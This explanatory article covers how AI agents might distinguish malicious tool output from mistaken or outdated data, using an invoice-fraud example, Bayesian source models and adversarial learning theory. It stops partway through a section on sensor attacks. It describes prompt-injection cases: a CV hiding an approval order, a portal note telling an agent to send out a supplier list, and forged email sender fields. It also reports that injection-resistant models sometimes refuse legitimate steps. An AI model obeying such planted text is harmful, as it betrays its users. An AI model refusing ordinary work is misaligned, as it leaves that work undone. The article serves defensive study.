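# Telling malicious data apart from wrong or stale data in AI agents

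## What kinds of bad data can an agent meet?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool (a web search, a database query, a command on a computer), reads the tool's output and uses it to pick the next step. People use agents to answer email, browse the web and write software. Tool output can be false because someone made a mistake, because the world has changed since someone wrote the record, or because someone wants the agent to go wrong. The agent has to tell good outputs from bad ones, often with little evidence of where either came from. It can't simply distrust every tool, because it calls tools to get information it doesn't have.

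### How a tool output reaches the model

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model continues this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, producing either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user.

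Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a wrong value that the agent picked up at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth. But when the conversation exceeds its length limit, Codex replaces it with a summary, which could well keep a false value without its source.

The tool output also arrives in the same stream as the instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources that deserve different degrees of trust are combined into one sequence of tokens and processed by the same layers of the model. Codex attaches a role to each item of its starting prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of weight). Such labels help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), none of the usual measures, whether labels, delimiters or written warnings, is a hard security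 boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a programmer can make a database engine treat an input as data whatever it contains, but can't do the same with a language model, which only predicts the next token.

### Error, staleness and malice

Erroneous data is false because of an honest mistake or a malfunction, as when a clerk swaps two digits or a scanner misreads a seven. Stale data was once true but no longer is, like last year's price list. Malicious data has been written, altered or selected by someone to mislead or steer the agent. It can be true, as when a seller shows an agent only the good reviews.

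These definitions depend on how a sentence got where it is, not on its content. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tampered with search results before agents read them. One of their planted answers to the question of who is Germany's chancellor was Olaf Scholz, who held the office until May 2025. A web page that names Scholz as the current chancellor may be a 2023 article that nobody has updated. Its author may have confused two chancellors, or someone may have planted the name, as in the experiment. The agent usually sees only the words, which are the same in all three cases.

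Bad data can also have more than one cause. A fraudster can resubmit a record that is no longer true, and a blogger can copy a lie in good faith.

Engineers have long sorted faults by intent as well as by effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, separates natural faults, such as a worn component or a noisy input line, from faults that people cause, and divides the human-caused faults by whether anyone meant harm.

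Research on language models has mostly started instead from knowledge conflicts, which are disagreements between what a model learned in training and what it reads, or between two things it reads. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation as sources of conflict within the text a model reads, and these are close to the three causes above. When text and training disagree, the text may well be more accurate. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common reason for such conflicts, and in those cases the model is out of date.

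Other classifications separate outdated information from false information but do not distinguish by motive. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes misinformation and temporal conflict among its six types of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which sorts conflicting search results, likewise has separate categories for outdated information and misinformation. It defines misinformation as incorrect or misleading content, which covers both honest mistakes and lies. That is reasonable if the aim is to answer a question correctly, but less so for an agent about to send money, because a liar will try to deceive it again.

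### A disputed account number

Take an agent that pays a company's invoices. An invoice arrives from a supplier whom the company has paid for years. Before paying, the agent looks the supplier up on a portal where suppliers keep their own details, and the bank account number there differs from the one in the company's ledger. At least four things could have happened:

- The supplier changed banks and updated the portal, so the portal is right and the ledger is stale.
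- Someone mistyped the number, either at the supplier or in the company's own accounts department.
- The portal holds an old record, of an account that the supplier closed before the company entered the present one in its ledger.
- A fraudster got hold of the supplier's login and put in a different account.

In all four cases, the agent sees two numbers that do not match. If the supplier really has changed banks, the tool output is correct, and an agent that sticks to its ledger will pay into a closed account. The knowledge conflict is a sign that one of the two numbers is wrong. To identify the cause, the agent also needs some idea of how probable each cause is, which it cannot get from the mismatch alone.

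### Injected instructions and false facts

A fraudster could write a line into the portal's notes field that orders the agent to send the company's supplier list to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. The underlying problem, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is that models follow any instructions that reach them and cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight to give it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker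 has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

But the fraudster could also just change the account number. The portal then contains no command, and the agent does exactly what its user asked, using a false account number. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One includes an order to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other says that buyers will get 90% of the price back after three days. If that promise is a lie, the second advertisement is as much an attack as the first, but the agent can't tell from the wording alone.

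Most defences deal with injected commands. Some scan tool outputs and remove text that looks like an instruction, while others restrict which tool calls the agent may make. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) review a range of these defences in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They distinguish "attribution confusion", where the agent mistakes someone else's command for its user's, from "judgment manipulation", where hostile content sways the agent's decision without any command. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot add a step. Qu and colleagues credit it with full protection against injected instructions but none for the agent's judgement. For example, a paper full of self-praise can still lead a reviewing agent to give it a high score without any unauthorised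 tool call.

Qu and colleagues propose that protecting an agent's judgement requires J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the data the agent must read, J is its decision, and δ is anything an attacker adds that has no bearing on the right answer. Adding δ should not change the decision. This condition suits the self-praise well, since praise does not change what a paper contributes. It is harder to apply to a planted account number, because the agent must read that field to do its job and cannot disregard its contents if it sees only the portal. Schlichtkrull concludes that the agent must look for outside evidence, because true and false claims generally look alike on the surface.

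Some attackers forge the information an agent uses to judge where data came from. An email contains fields that the mail service fills in, such as the sender's address, and fields that anyone can fill in, such as the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, got models to read text from an attacker's email as if it were the service's record of a message from somebody else. The agent continues with its user's task but is mistaken about who sent the message. Against the best agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and these forgeries in up to 50%. Choi and colleagues count both as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition used here, the forgery is false information about where the data came from.

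Honest tool outputs are full of instructions, so an agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in them. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, give the example of a website that asks the user to enter the code sent to their inbox. An agent that will not act on this request cannot finish the job, and they found that models trained to resist injection do sometimes stop at such a step, which is one of several drawbacks of these defences. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats a command in outside data as necessary for an indirect injection but not sufficient, because whether it is an attack depends on who authorised it. In the invoice case, the wording is little help, since a supplier with a new bank and a fraudster will both write "please pay future invoices to this account".

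### Sensitivity and bias

Adding a warning about fraud to an agent's prompt may well make the agent accept fewer false account numbers. This does not show that the agent has become better at spotting them, because it may be accepting fewer numbers of every sort. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people and machines pick out a signal from noise, measures how well an agent spots false numbers separately from how readily it rejects numbers in general.

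The theory supposes that every item leaves the judge with an impression of how sound it is. Good items make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts whatever comes out above some threshold. Let H be the share of good items that the judge accepts and F the share of bad items that it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.645 and z(0.2) is about −0.842. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad items make. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative for a judge who accepts easily and positive for a reluctant one. Both formulas assume that impressions of good and bad items follow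 bell curves of equal width.

Here is a judge before and after a warning:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.645 | 0 | 1.645 | −0.82 |
| After | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.806 | −0.842 | 1.648 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity is about 1.65 both times, so the judge has become more cautious but no better at telling bad items from good ones. Out of every hundred bad items it now lets through 30 fewer, and out of every hundred good ones it turns away 16 more. That trade-off may be worthwhile if fraud is common or a wrong payment costs much more than a late one. The simple difference H − F would hide the trade-off, because it rises from 45 to 59 percentage points, which looks like an improvement in judgement. Researchers often report differences of this kind.

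Language models show the same pattern. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had models rate the credibility of texts with and without first seeing various warnings and examples of misinformation. Most of these changed the models' bias more than their discrimination. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and by now old model, even a message unrelated to the task made the ratings more sceptical but hardly changed discrimination. It shifted c by roughly 0.3, about as much as some sets of examples did. The "bad" texts were machine-written stories, and when the researchers checked 150 of them, they found none that was verifiably false. The test therefore measured how well models tell generated text from official text, and it is little evidence of how well they catch lies.

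Another test by Kanaan and colleagues is closer to the invoice example. They wrote 196 false notices asking for a payment, a password or a change of schedule, paired each with a genuine one, and let models act on them with simulated tools. On these notices, a plain warning did improve discrimination in all five models' credibility ratings, but its effect on actions was different. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out 29% of the false requests without the warning and 7% with it, while its rate on the genuine requests fell from 89% to 48%. These rates give a d′ of 1.78 without the warning and 1.43 with it, and a c of −0.34 without it and 0.76 with it. With 196 pairs and one attempt at each, the drop in d′ could be due to chance, but the warning brought no improvement in d′.

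People can do better than that with training. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, re-analysed 33 experiments in which games or videos prepared a total of 37,025 participants for manipulative news. The participants got better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without becoming more inclined to reject news in general.

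## How should belief change when a source may be mistaken, out of date or hostile?

A report supports a claim to the extent that the source would be more likely to give that report if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each possible explanation of the report has a prior, its probability before the report arrived, and a likelihood, the probability of seeing this report if the explanation is correct. The explanation's posterior, its probability after the report, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the explanations. The likelihood depends on the source's competence (whether it knows the truth) and benevolence (whether it wants to tell the truth), and an agent reading a tool output may be unsure of both.

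### Mistakes and lies

Two centuries ago the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, already kept competence and benevolence apart. His witness reports which of n numbered tickets came out of an urn. Let p be the probability that the witness is not trying to deceive, and r the probability that the witness has not misread the ticket. An honest witness who read correctly names the right ticket. An honest witness who misread it names a wrong one, and so does a liar who read it correctly. A liar who misread it may name the right ticket by accident. If mistaken and lying witnesses pick their wrong tickets at random, the probability that the named ticket really came out is

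pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Here pr is the chance that the witness is both honest and right, and the rest is the small chance that a lie cancels out a mistake. With many tickets, the chance of such a cancellation nearly disappears, so a witness who is 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to have read correctly gives a correct report about 81% of the time. Swapping p and r doesn't change the result, so as long as liars choose at random, it makes no difference to the listener whether a source is careless or dishonest.

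But liars usually have a reason to prefer one lie to another. Laplace's book for general readers, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, has an urn with 1,000 numbers and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. The witness announces number 79. If liars choose at random, the probability that 79 came out is 90%. Now suppose the witness has staked money on 79 and, when lying, would name it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The two explanations then have these weights:

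- 79 came out and the witness told the truth: 1/1000 × 9/10 = 0.0009
- Another number came out and the witness lied by naming 79: 999/1000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 0.0111

The probability that 79 came out is therefore 0.0009/0.0120, or 7.5%. The witness lies no more often than before, but the lies are concentrated on values that benefit the witness, whereas honest mistakes are spread over many wrong values.

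### One surprising report

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann leave motives out. In their model, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with its main rival, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source pays no attention to the truth and asserts the claim with a fixed probability a, for which one half is the usual choice. The likelihood of a report in favour of the claim is then:

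| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | 1 | 0 |
| Unreliable source | a | a |

Few real sources toss coins. The coin stands for the recipient's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its answers. Let q be the prior probability of the claim and t the prior probability that the source is reliable. After one report in favour,

belief in the claim = q[t + (1 − t)a] / [qt + (1 − t)a]

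trust in the source = qt / [qt + (1 − t)a]

Both formulas divide by the total probability of the report. The report can occur because the claim is true and the source is reliable (qt), or because an unreliable source happened to assert it ((1 − t)a). Trust after the report is qt divided by that total. If t is 0, belief in the claim stays at q, because a source that is certain to be guessing provides no information about the claim. Trust rises when q is greater than a and falls when q is smaller.

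Suppose t and a are both 0.5 and the claim is unlikely, with q at 0.3. The report lowers trust in the source from 0.5 to about 0.38 and raises belief in the claim from 0.3 to 0.56. If the claim's prior were 0.7, a report from the same source would raise belief to 0.88. A surprising report should therefore reduce trust in the source, and the recipient should believe it less than an ordinary report from that source, though the claim still becomes more probable than it was. Only a source that tends to report falsehoods could make the claim less probable, and this model has no such sources.

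If a second source, independent of the first and equally trusted, reports the same thing, belief in the claim rises to 0.79 and trust in the original source recovers to 0.53. A third such source raises them to 0.92 and 0.61. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) found the same dip and recovery in people's ratings of sources in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. The ratings fell again when people learned that the sources shared a background.

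Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Laplace considered two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who report the same number drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability rises to 2079/2080, because two independent liars would seldom choose the same wrong number. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) describes this as reasoning that a story is too odd not to be true. Laplace pointed out that this reasoning fails if the liars can confer. Similarly, someone who controls both a supplier's portal and its mailbox can make the two agree on any account number.

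Consulting the same source again is a poor substitute for finding another one. Merdes and colleagues simulated this with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source's reliability can lie anywhere between 0 (always wrong) and 1 (always right). If m is the recipient's average estimate of that reliability, a report in favour changes belief in the claim from q to

mq / [mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)]

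At m = 0.5 the report changes nothing, and below 0.5 it counts against the claim, so a recipient could in principle learn that a source always lies. In the simulations, recipients started with belief q at 0.5 and average trust m at two thirds, got ten reports from one source, and failed to detect consistent liars. They failed because the liar's first report raises belief in the falsehood to 0.67. The second report then agrees with what the recipient believes, so it raises belief to 0.8 and average trust from 0.67 to 0.70. Recipients who revised their trust in this way did hardly better than recipients who never revised it. They could recognise liars only if they knew beforehand how often claims of this kind are true, and even then not always.

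An agent that looks up the same supplier ten times and gets the same account number each time has learned almost nothing about whether the number is right. Checking the source on questions with known answers is more useful. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* includes this kind of calibration among the strategies for getting evidence from an imperfect instrument. An agent could look up suppliers whose bank details it knows for certain, which would expose a badly kept portal but not a fraudster who has changed a single record.

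### Sources that mean to mislead

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model in which the source's knowledge and intent are both unknown. They wanted to explain how young children decide whose word to take for the name of an object. From the label ℓ that an informant gives, the learner infers the correct label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and whether the informant is helpful (h = 1) or deceptive (h = −1):

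P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, a combination of truth, knowledge and intent is credible if it was probable to begin with and would have been likely to produce this label. The likelihood runs through b, the informant's own belief:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ_b P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | k, s)

This adds up, over everything the informant might believe, the chance of holding that belief and then giving this label. A knowledgeable informant believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes any of the n possible labels with probability 1/n. The choice of label follows the rule

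P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

A helpful informant tends to choose the label most likely to make the learner share the informant's belief. For a deceptive informant the exponent is −1, which turns the probability upside down, so that the informant prefers labels that lead the learner away from that belief. In Shafto and colleagues' model these are strong tendencies. Taken to the extreme, they give:

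| Informant | Chance of giving the right label | Chance of giving one particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 1 | 0 |
| Ignorant, with either intent | 1/n | 1/n |
| Knowledgeable and deceptive | 0 | 1/(n − 1) |

An ignorant informant's intent makes no difference, because someone who doesn't know the truth can't steer anyone away from it. How much can be learned from a known liar depends on the number of alternatives. If a sweet is under one of two cups, a liar who has looked gives the answer away by pointing to the wrong cup, and most four-year-olds who have been warned about the liar choose the other one. With four cups, the liar's pointing only raises the probability of each of the other three from a quarter to a third. Ruling out one false bank account number barely narrows the search for the true one, because there are so many possible numbers.

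The listener also has to know that the source is lying. Suppose the sweet is equally likely to be under either of two cups, and the informant, who has looked, is honest with probability w and otherwise lies by pointing to the wrong cup. The sweet is then under the indicated cup with probability w. When w is one half, the listener learns nothing from the pointing, but could find the sweet if they knew whether the informant was honest or lying.

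Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that real deceivers don't lie every time, since telling the truth can help them deceive later. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, analyse insiders whose announcements move share prices. Because even an honest insider's information is sometimes wrong, a false announcement doesn't prove dishonesty, and a manipulator can mislead the market repeatedly without anyone being certain of it.

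Other sources choose which true facts to report. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, describes an investigator paid by a drug company who reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. For such a source, the relevant likelihood is the probability that it would choose to mention this fact, given what else it could have mentioned.

### What the source stands to gain

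Shafto and colleagues' informants are either for the listener or against. Many sources just want something for themselves, and what they want sometimes coincides with the listener's interest. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about personal gain. If the listener's possible actions are x, the speaker values each one at

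R(x) = λR_L(x) + (1 − λ)R_S(x)

where R_L is what the listener gets out of the action, R_S is what the speaker gets out of it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the speaker gives to the listener's interests. The speaker then chooses a statement u with probability

P(u) ∝ exp[β Σ_x R(x) π(x | u)]

Here π(x | u) is the probability that a listener who took the statement at face value would do x, and β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most profitable statement. In words, the speaker predicts what a trusting listener would do after each possible statement, and prefers statements that lead to actions the speaker values. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the statement to the reward:

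P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

and averages over the speaker's possible gains and degrees of selfishness.

If λ is 0, R_L drops out of the speaker's calculation. The speaker would say the same thing whether the action was good or bad for the listener, so the likelihood is the same either way and the listener's belief should not change. In Oktar and colleagues' simulations, with three actions each worth 0 or 1, a listener who believed the speaker to be purely selfish ignored the recommendation, while one who believed the speaker to be purely altruistic accepted it however much the speaker stood to gain. When the listener believed the speaker to be partly selfish, a larger gain for the speaker made the recommendation less convincing, because the gain would explain the recommendation even if the action did not benefit the listener.

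Oktar and colleagues also had 77 adults rate a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a referral bonus of between nothing and $1,000. Higher bonuses lowered the ratings, but less so when participants considered the recommender more altruistic. Ratings could fall below the neutral midpoint when the recommendation came from a stranger. This has no counterpart in the simulations, where a selfish speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's and the advice is therefore worthless. In a fraud, the thief gains what the payer loses, so an agent that knew a thief wanted it to use an account would have good reason not to. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, has since used Oktar and colleagues' model as a standard for evaluating language models.

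None of these models accounts for stale data, which is neither a guess nor a lie. An old record's reliability depends on its age and on how often the facts change. If 2% of suppliers change banks each year and nobody updates the records, a record that was correct four years ago has a 0.98⁴, or about 92%, chance of still being correct. When it is wrong, it usually contains the supplier's former account rather than random digits, which matters for the invoice.

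### The disputed account number in figures

The supplier's portal gives one bank account number and the company's ledger gives another. Suppose that for an invoice of this kind, there is a 0.02 chance that the supplier has really changed banks, a 0.005 chance that someone has mistyped the number in the portal, a 0.003 chance that the portal holds an old record, and a 0.001 chance that a fraudster has changed the number. (If payments to the ledger's number have gone through for years, any typing error has to be in the portal.) These chances add up to only 0.029 because the two numbers match on most invoices. When they don't match, the probability that the supplier has really changed banks is 0.02/0.029, or 69%.

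The agent now runs a checksum on the portal's number. Many account numbers contain check digits, which the bank calculates from the other digits so that a program can catch typing errors. A random error passes this test about 1 time in 97. The supplier's new account, its old account and the fraudster's account are all genuine accounts, so they always pass. The portal's number passes, and multiplying each prior by the chance of passing gives:

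| Explanation | Prior weight | Chance of passing | Weight after the check | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change of bank | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Typing error | 0.005 | 1/97 | 0.00005 | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Old portal record | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Fraud | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Now that the number has passed the check, the agent is justified in being more confident that the portal is right. But fraud has also become slightly more likely. A real change is still 20 times as probable as fraud, because both would produce a number that passes. If the number had failed, the agent would have known it was a typing error.

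Fraud's share of the cases in which the portal is wrong has risen from 11% to about 25%, because the validity check has removed nearly all the typing errors and none of the frauds. Any test that a deliberate forger can satisfy, such as a rule about date format or a list of permitted values, has a similar effect. Data that passes contains fewer errors, but a larger share of them is deliberate. Old records also pass the check and now make up about 74% of the remaining false cases, so an agent that blamed fraud for every false number would still usually be wrong.

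### If the fraud prior is wrong

The main weakness of this calculation is that the priors are guesses. With a fraud prior ten times lower or higher, and everything else unchanged, the probabilities after the check are:

| Fraud prior | Real change | Old record | Fraud | Fraud's share of the false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 86.4% | 13.0% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 83.2% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 25% |
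| 0.01 | 60.5% | 9.1% | 30.3% | 77% |

A real change remains the most probable explanation throughout, but the probability of fraud ranges from 1 in 230 to nearly 1 in 3. Depending on what a mistake would cost, an agent that pays a large invoice without asking anyone might be acting sensibly at the low end of that range and recklessly at the high end. The checksum's effect depends less on the guessed prior. It increases fraud's share of the false explanations in every row, from 1% to 3% with the lowest prior and from 56% to 77% with the highest.

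A company can estimate some of the priors by counting how often its suppliers have changed banks and how many portal entries have turned out to be old. The prior for fraud is harder to estimate, because some fraud goes unnoticed and its rate can depend on how the agent behaves. If fraudsters learn that an agent pays any account number with valid check digits, they will presumably try more often, and a prior based on last year's cases will be too low.

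The agent can also look for evidence that separates fraud from the other explanations, which the checksum could not do. Suppose the new number appeared within an hour of a password reset on the supplier's account, and this timing is ten times as likely under fraud as under any other explanation. The probability of fraud then rises from 4.2% to 30.3%, the same effect as a tenfold higher prior.

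## What separates an attack from a fault in the pattern of errors?

A single false account number looks the same whether a clerk mistyped it or a fraudster planted it. Several errors together give more evidence of the cause. Honest errors are usually unrelated to the decision the agent is about to make, so they scatter across the data. An attacker puts errors where they will change the decision, makes them look plausible, and often repeats them in sources that seem separate.

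### Where the errors fall

Suppose a supplier's record has 20 fields and a careless clerk is equally likely to get any of them wrong. One in 20 of the clerk's errors will be in the account number, whereas a fraudster who wants the money always changes that field. If the account number is the only error in the record, that favours fraud over carelessness by 20 to 1. The real ratio would be lower, because account numbers are long and long fields get more typing errors. A misspelt street and a wrong postcode in the same record would make carelessness more likely, unless the fraudster added them as cover.

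The direction of the errors matters too. If honest slips in invoice totals are independent and favour the buyer as often as the supplier, the probability that ten in a row favour the supplier is 1 in 1,024. But one-sided errors can have honest causes. A price list from before a period of inflation understates every price, and a program that confuses pounds with pence makes the same mistake on every invoice. If a supplier double-checks only the totals that look too low, most of the remaining errors will be overcharges, even if the supplier didn't mean to cheat. So a one-sided pattern is good evidence against independent slips, but much weaker evidence of malice.

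### Three pages that agree

Suppose an agent considers both answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely, then finds three web pages that agree, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If three authors worked independently, all three pages are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the shared answer is correct with probability 0.512/0.520, or 98.5%. If one author wrote all three pages, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability is 80%. If that author is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, the probability is 50%.

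Usually the agent doesn't know how many authors there were. The probability that the shared answer is correct then depends on how likely a single author is:

| Chance that one author wrote all three | If that author is right 80% of the time | If that author is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Finding more pages may not help. Take the 10% row and the honest author. With ten unanimous pages instead of three, the probability falls from 95.2% to 89.8%, and with twenty it falls to 81.9%. Twenty independent pages that are each right 80% of the time would all be right together only about once in 87 attempts, so such perfect agreement suggests that one person wrote them all. (This assumes that a single author is no less likely to produce twenty pages than three.)

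Independent sources rarely give the same wrong answer when many wrong answers are possible, so three pages with the same wrong account number almost certainly have a common origin. That origin could be innocent, such as an old press release that three bloggers copied.

### Random and hostile errors in learning

Computer scientists have worked out how much damage the two sorts of error do to a program that learns from examples. The program might learn to sort invoices into those to pay and those to refuse, using past invoices that somebody has labelled. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a careless teacher who reverses each label with probability η, independently of everything else. A candidate rule that is wrong about a share d of all cases will disagree with the teacher's labels at the rate

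d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

A rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. If each label is flipped at random with probability η, and the rule is wrong in a fraction d of cases, the expected rate of disagreement is d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with d, so the correct rule has the fewest disagreements in the long run. At η = 0.4, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees with 42%.

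A learner needs many examples to notice so small a difference. To choose among N rules, with a tolerated error of ε and a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

examples. For 1,000 rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, that comes to about 3,300 examples if the teacher gets a tenth of the labels wrong, and about 53,000 at four tenths. With perfect labels, about 100 would do. At one half the labels contain no information, and no number of examples is enough.

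This result holds only if the teacher's mistakes are independent and affect the labels but not the invoices. It also doesn't account for computing time. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be infeasible in practice.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace the careless teacher with an adversary. The adversary takes over each example with probability β and can then supply anything at all, knowing the correct rule and everything the learner has stored. A learner can get its error below ε only if

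β < ε/(1 + ε)

For an ε of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Suppose a company pays supplier V and refuses supplier X, and the learner has to find out whether it pays U and refuses W or pays W and refuses U. In the first situation, the company pays U, and genuine examples of paid invoices are 90% from V and 10% from U. The adversary replaces one example in eleven with an invoice from W, so out of eleven "paid" invoices, on average nine are from V, one is from U and one is from W. In the second situation, the company pays W, the genuine examples are 90% from V and 10% from W, and the adversary plants invoices from U at the same rate, which produces the same mix. If the adversary does the same to the refused invoices, no amount of data can show whether the company pays U or W, and a wrong guess misjudges 10% of the invoices.

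Random mistakes would do far less harm than the same number of errors from an adversary, who puts them all on the one supplier in doubt. If a clerk mislabels one invoice in eleven at random and 90% of the refused invoices come from X, most of the mislabelled ones also come from X. In the first situation, the learner would then see W among the paid invoices only a tenth as often as U, and could easily tell which supplier the company pays.

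Kearns and Li's limit holds for any learning method that must work for every possible mix of examples, however much data or computing power it uses. A learner that knew more about the mix might do better. They also show that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works when β is below ε/4, given enough examples and time. They found that random noise is much harder to tolerate if the learner sees only one class of example. A program that studies only paid invoices, and has only an upper bound on the noise rate, faces the same limit of ε/(1 + ε) even if the errors are random.

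"Malicious" here means the worst case, whatever its cause. Kearns and Li wanted their results to cover faulty hardware as well, since a failing transmission line can corrupt a run of data unpredictably. The contrast between the two kinds of noise is still standard, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates that in several adversarial models, a learner essentially cannot get its error below the noise rate. These theorems apply fairly directly to a company that trains a fraud filter on past invoices, but less directly to an agent checking a single invoice.

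### How many participants must be honest

A related problem arises in groups of computers that must act together even when some of them fail. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, present it as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who then tell one another what they received. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

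With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can make it impossible for a loyal lieutenant to tell who is lying. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander is a traitor who sent different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases. With a third lieutenant, each loyal lieutenant can follow the majority of the three values it receives, and one traitor can no longer prevent them from agreeing. In general, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

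The result assumes that every message arrives intact, and that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. The sender can still write anything, so a lieutenant can misquote the commander. Unforgeable signatures prevent this, and Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors.

Machines that fail only by crashing and going silent are much easier to deal with. Anything such a machine sends is correct, so f + 1 copies of a record are enough for one to survive f crashes. Systems that can't tell a slow machine from a crashed one typically need 2f + 1 copies. The Byzantine model, like the malicious noise model, also covers accidents, because a damaged component can send different values to different neighbours.

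An agent that consults several sources on its own has an easier task than the generals, because it doesn't have to agree with anyone else. If f sources are under hostile control and the honest ones are all correct, 2f + 1 sources are enough, because the f + 1 honest ones outvote the rest. But someone who controls two out of three pages wins the vote. The agent also has to know who sent each message. The forged email fields that Choi and colleagues tested break that assumption.

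### Faults and attacks on a robot's sensors

Park, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, tried to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults on a small unmanned vehicle. Two wheel encoders and a GPS receiver each measure the vehicle's speed, and each can give wrong readings without an attack, as when a wheel slips on snow or the receiver loses its satellites between tall buildings. An older method treated a sensor as compromised as soon as its reading didn't fit with the others.

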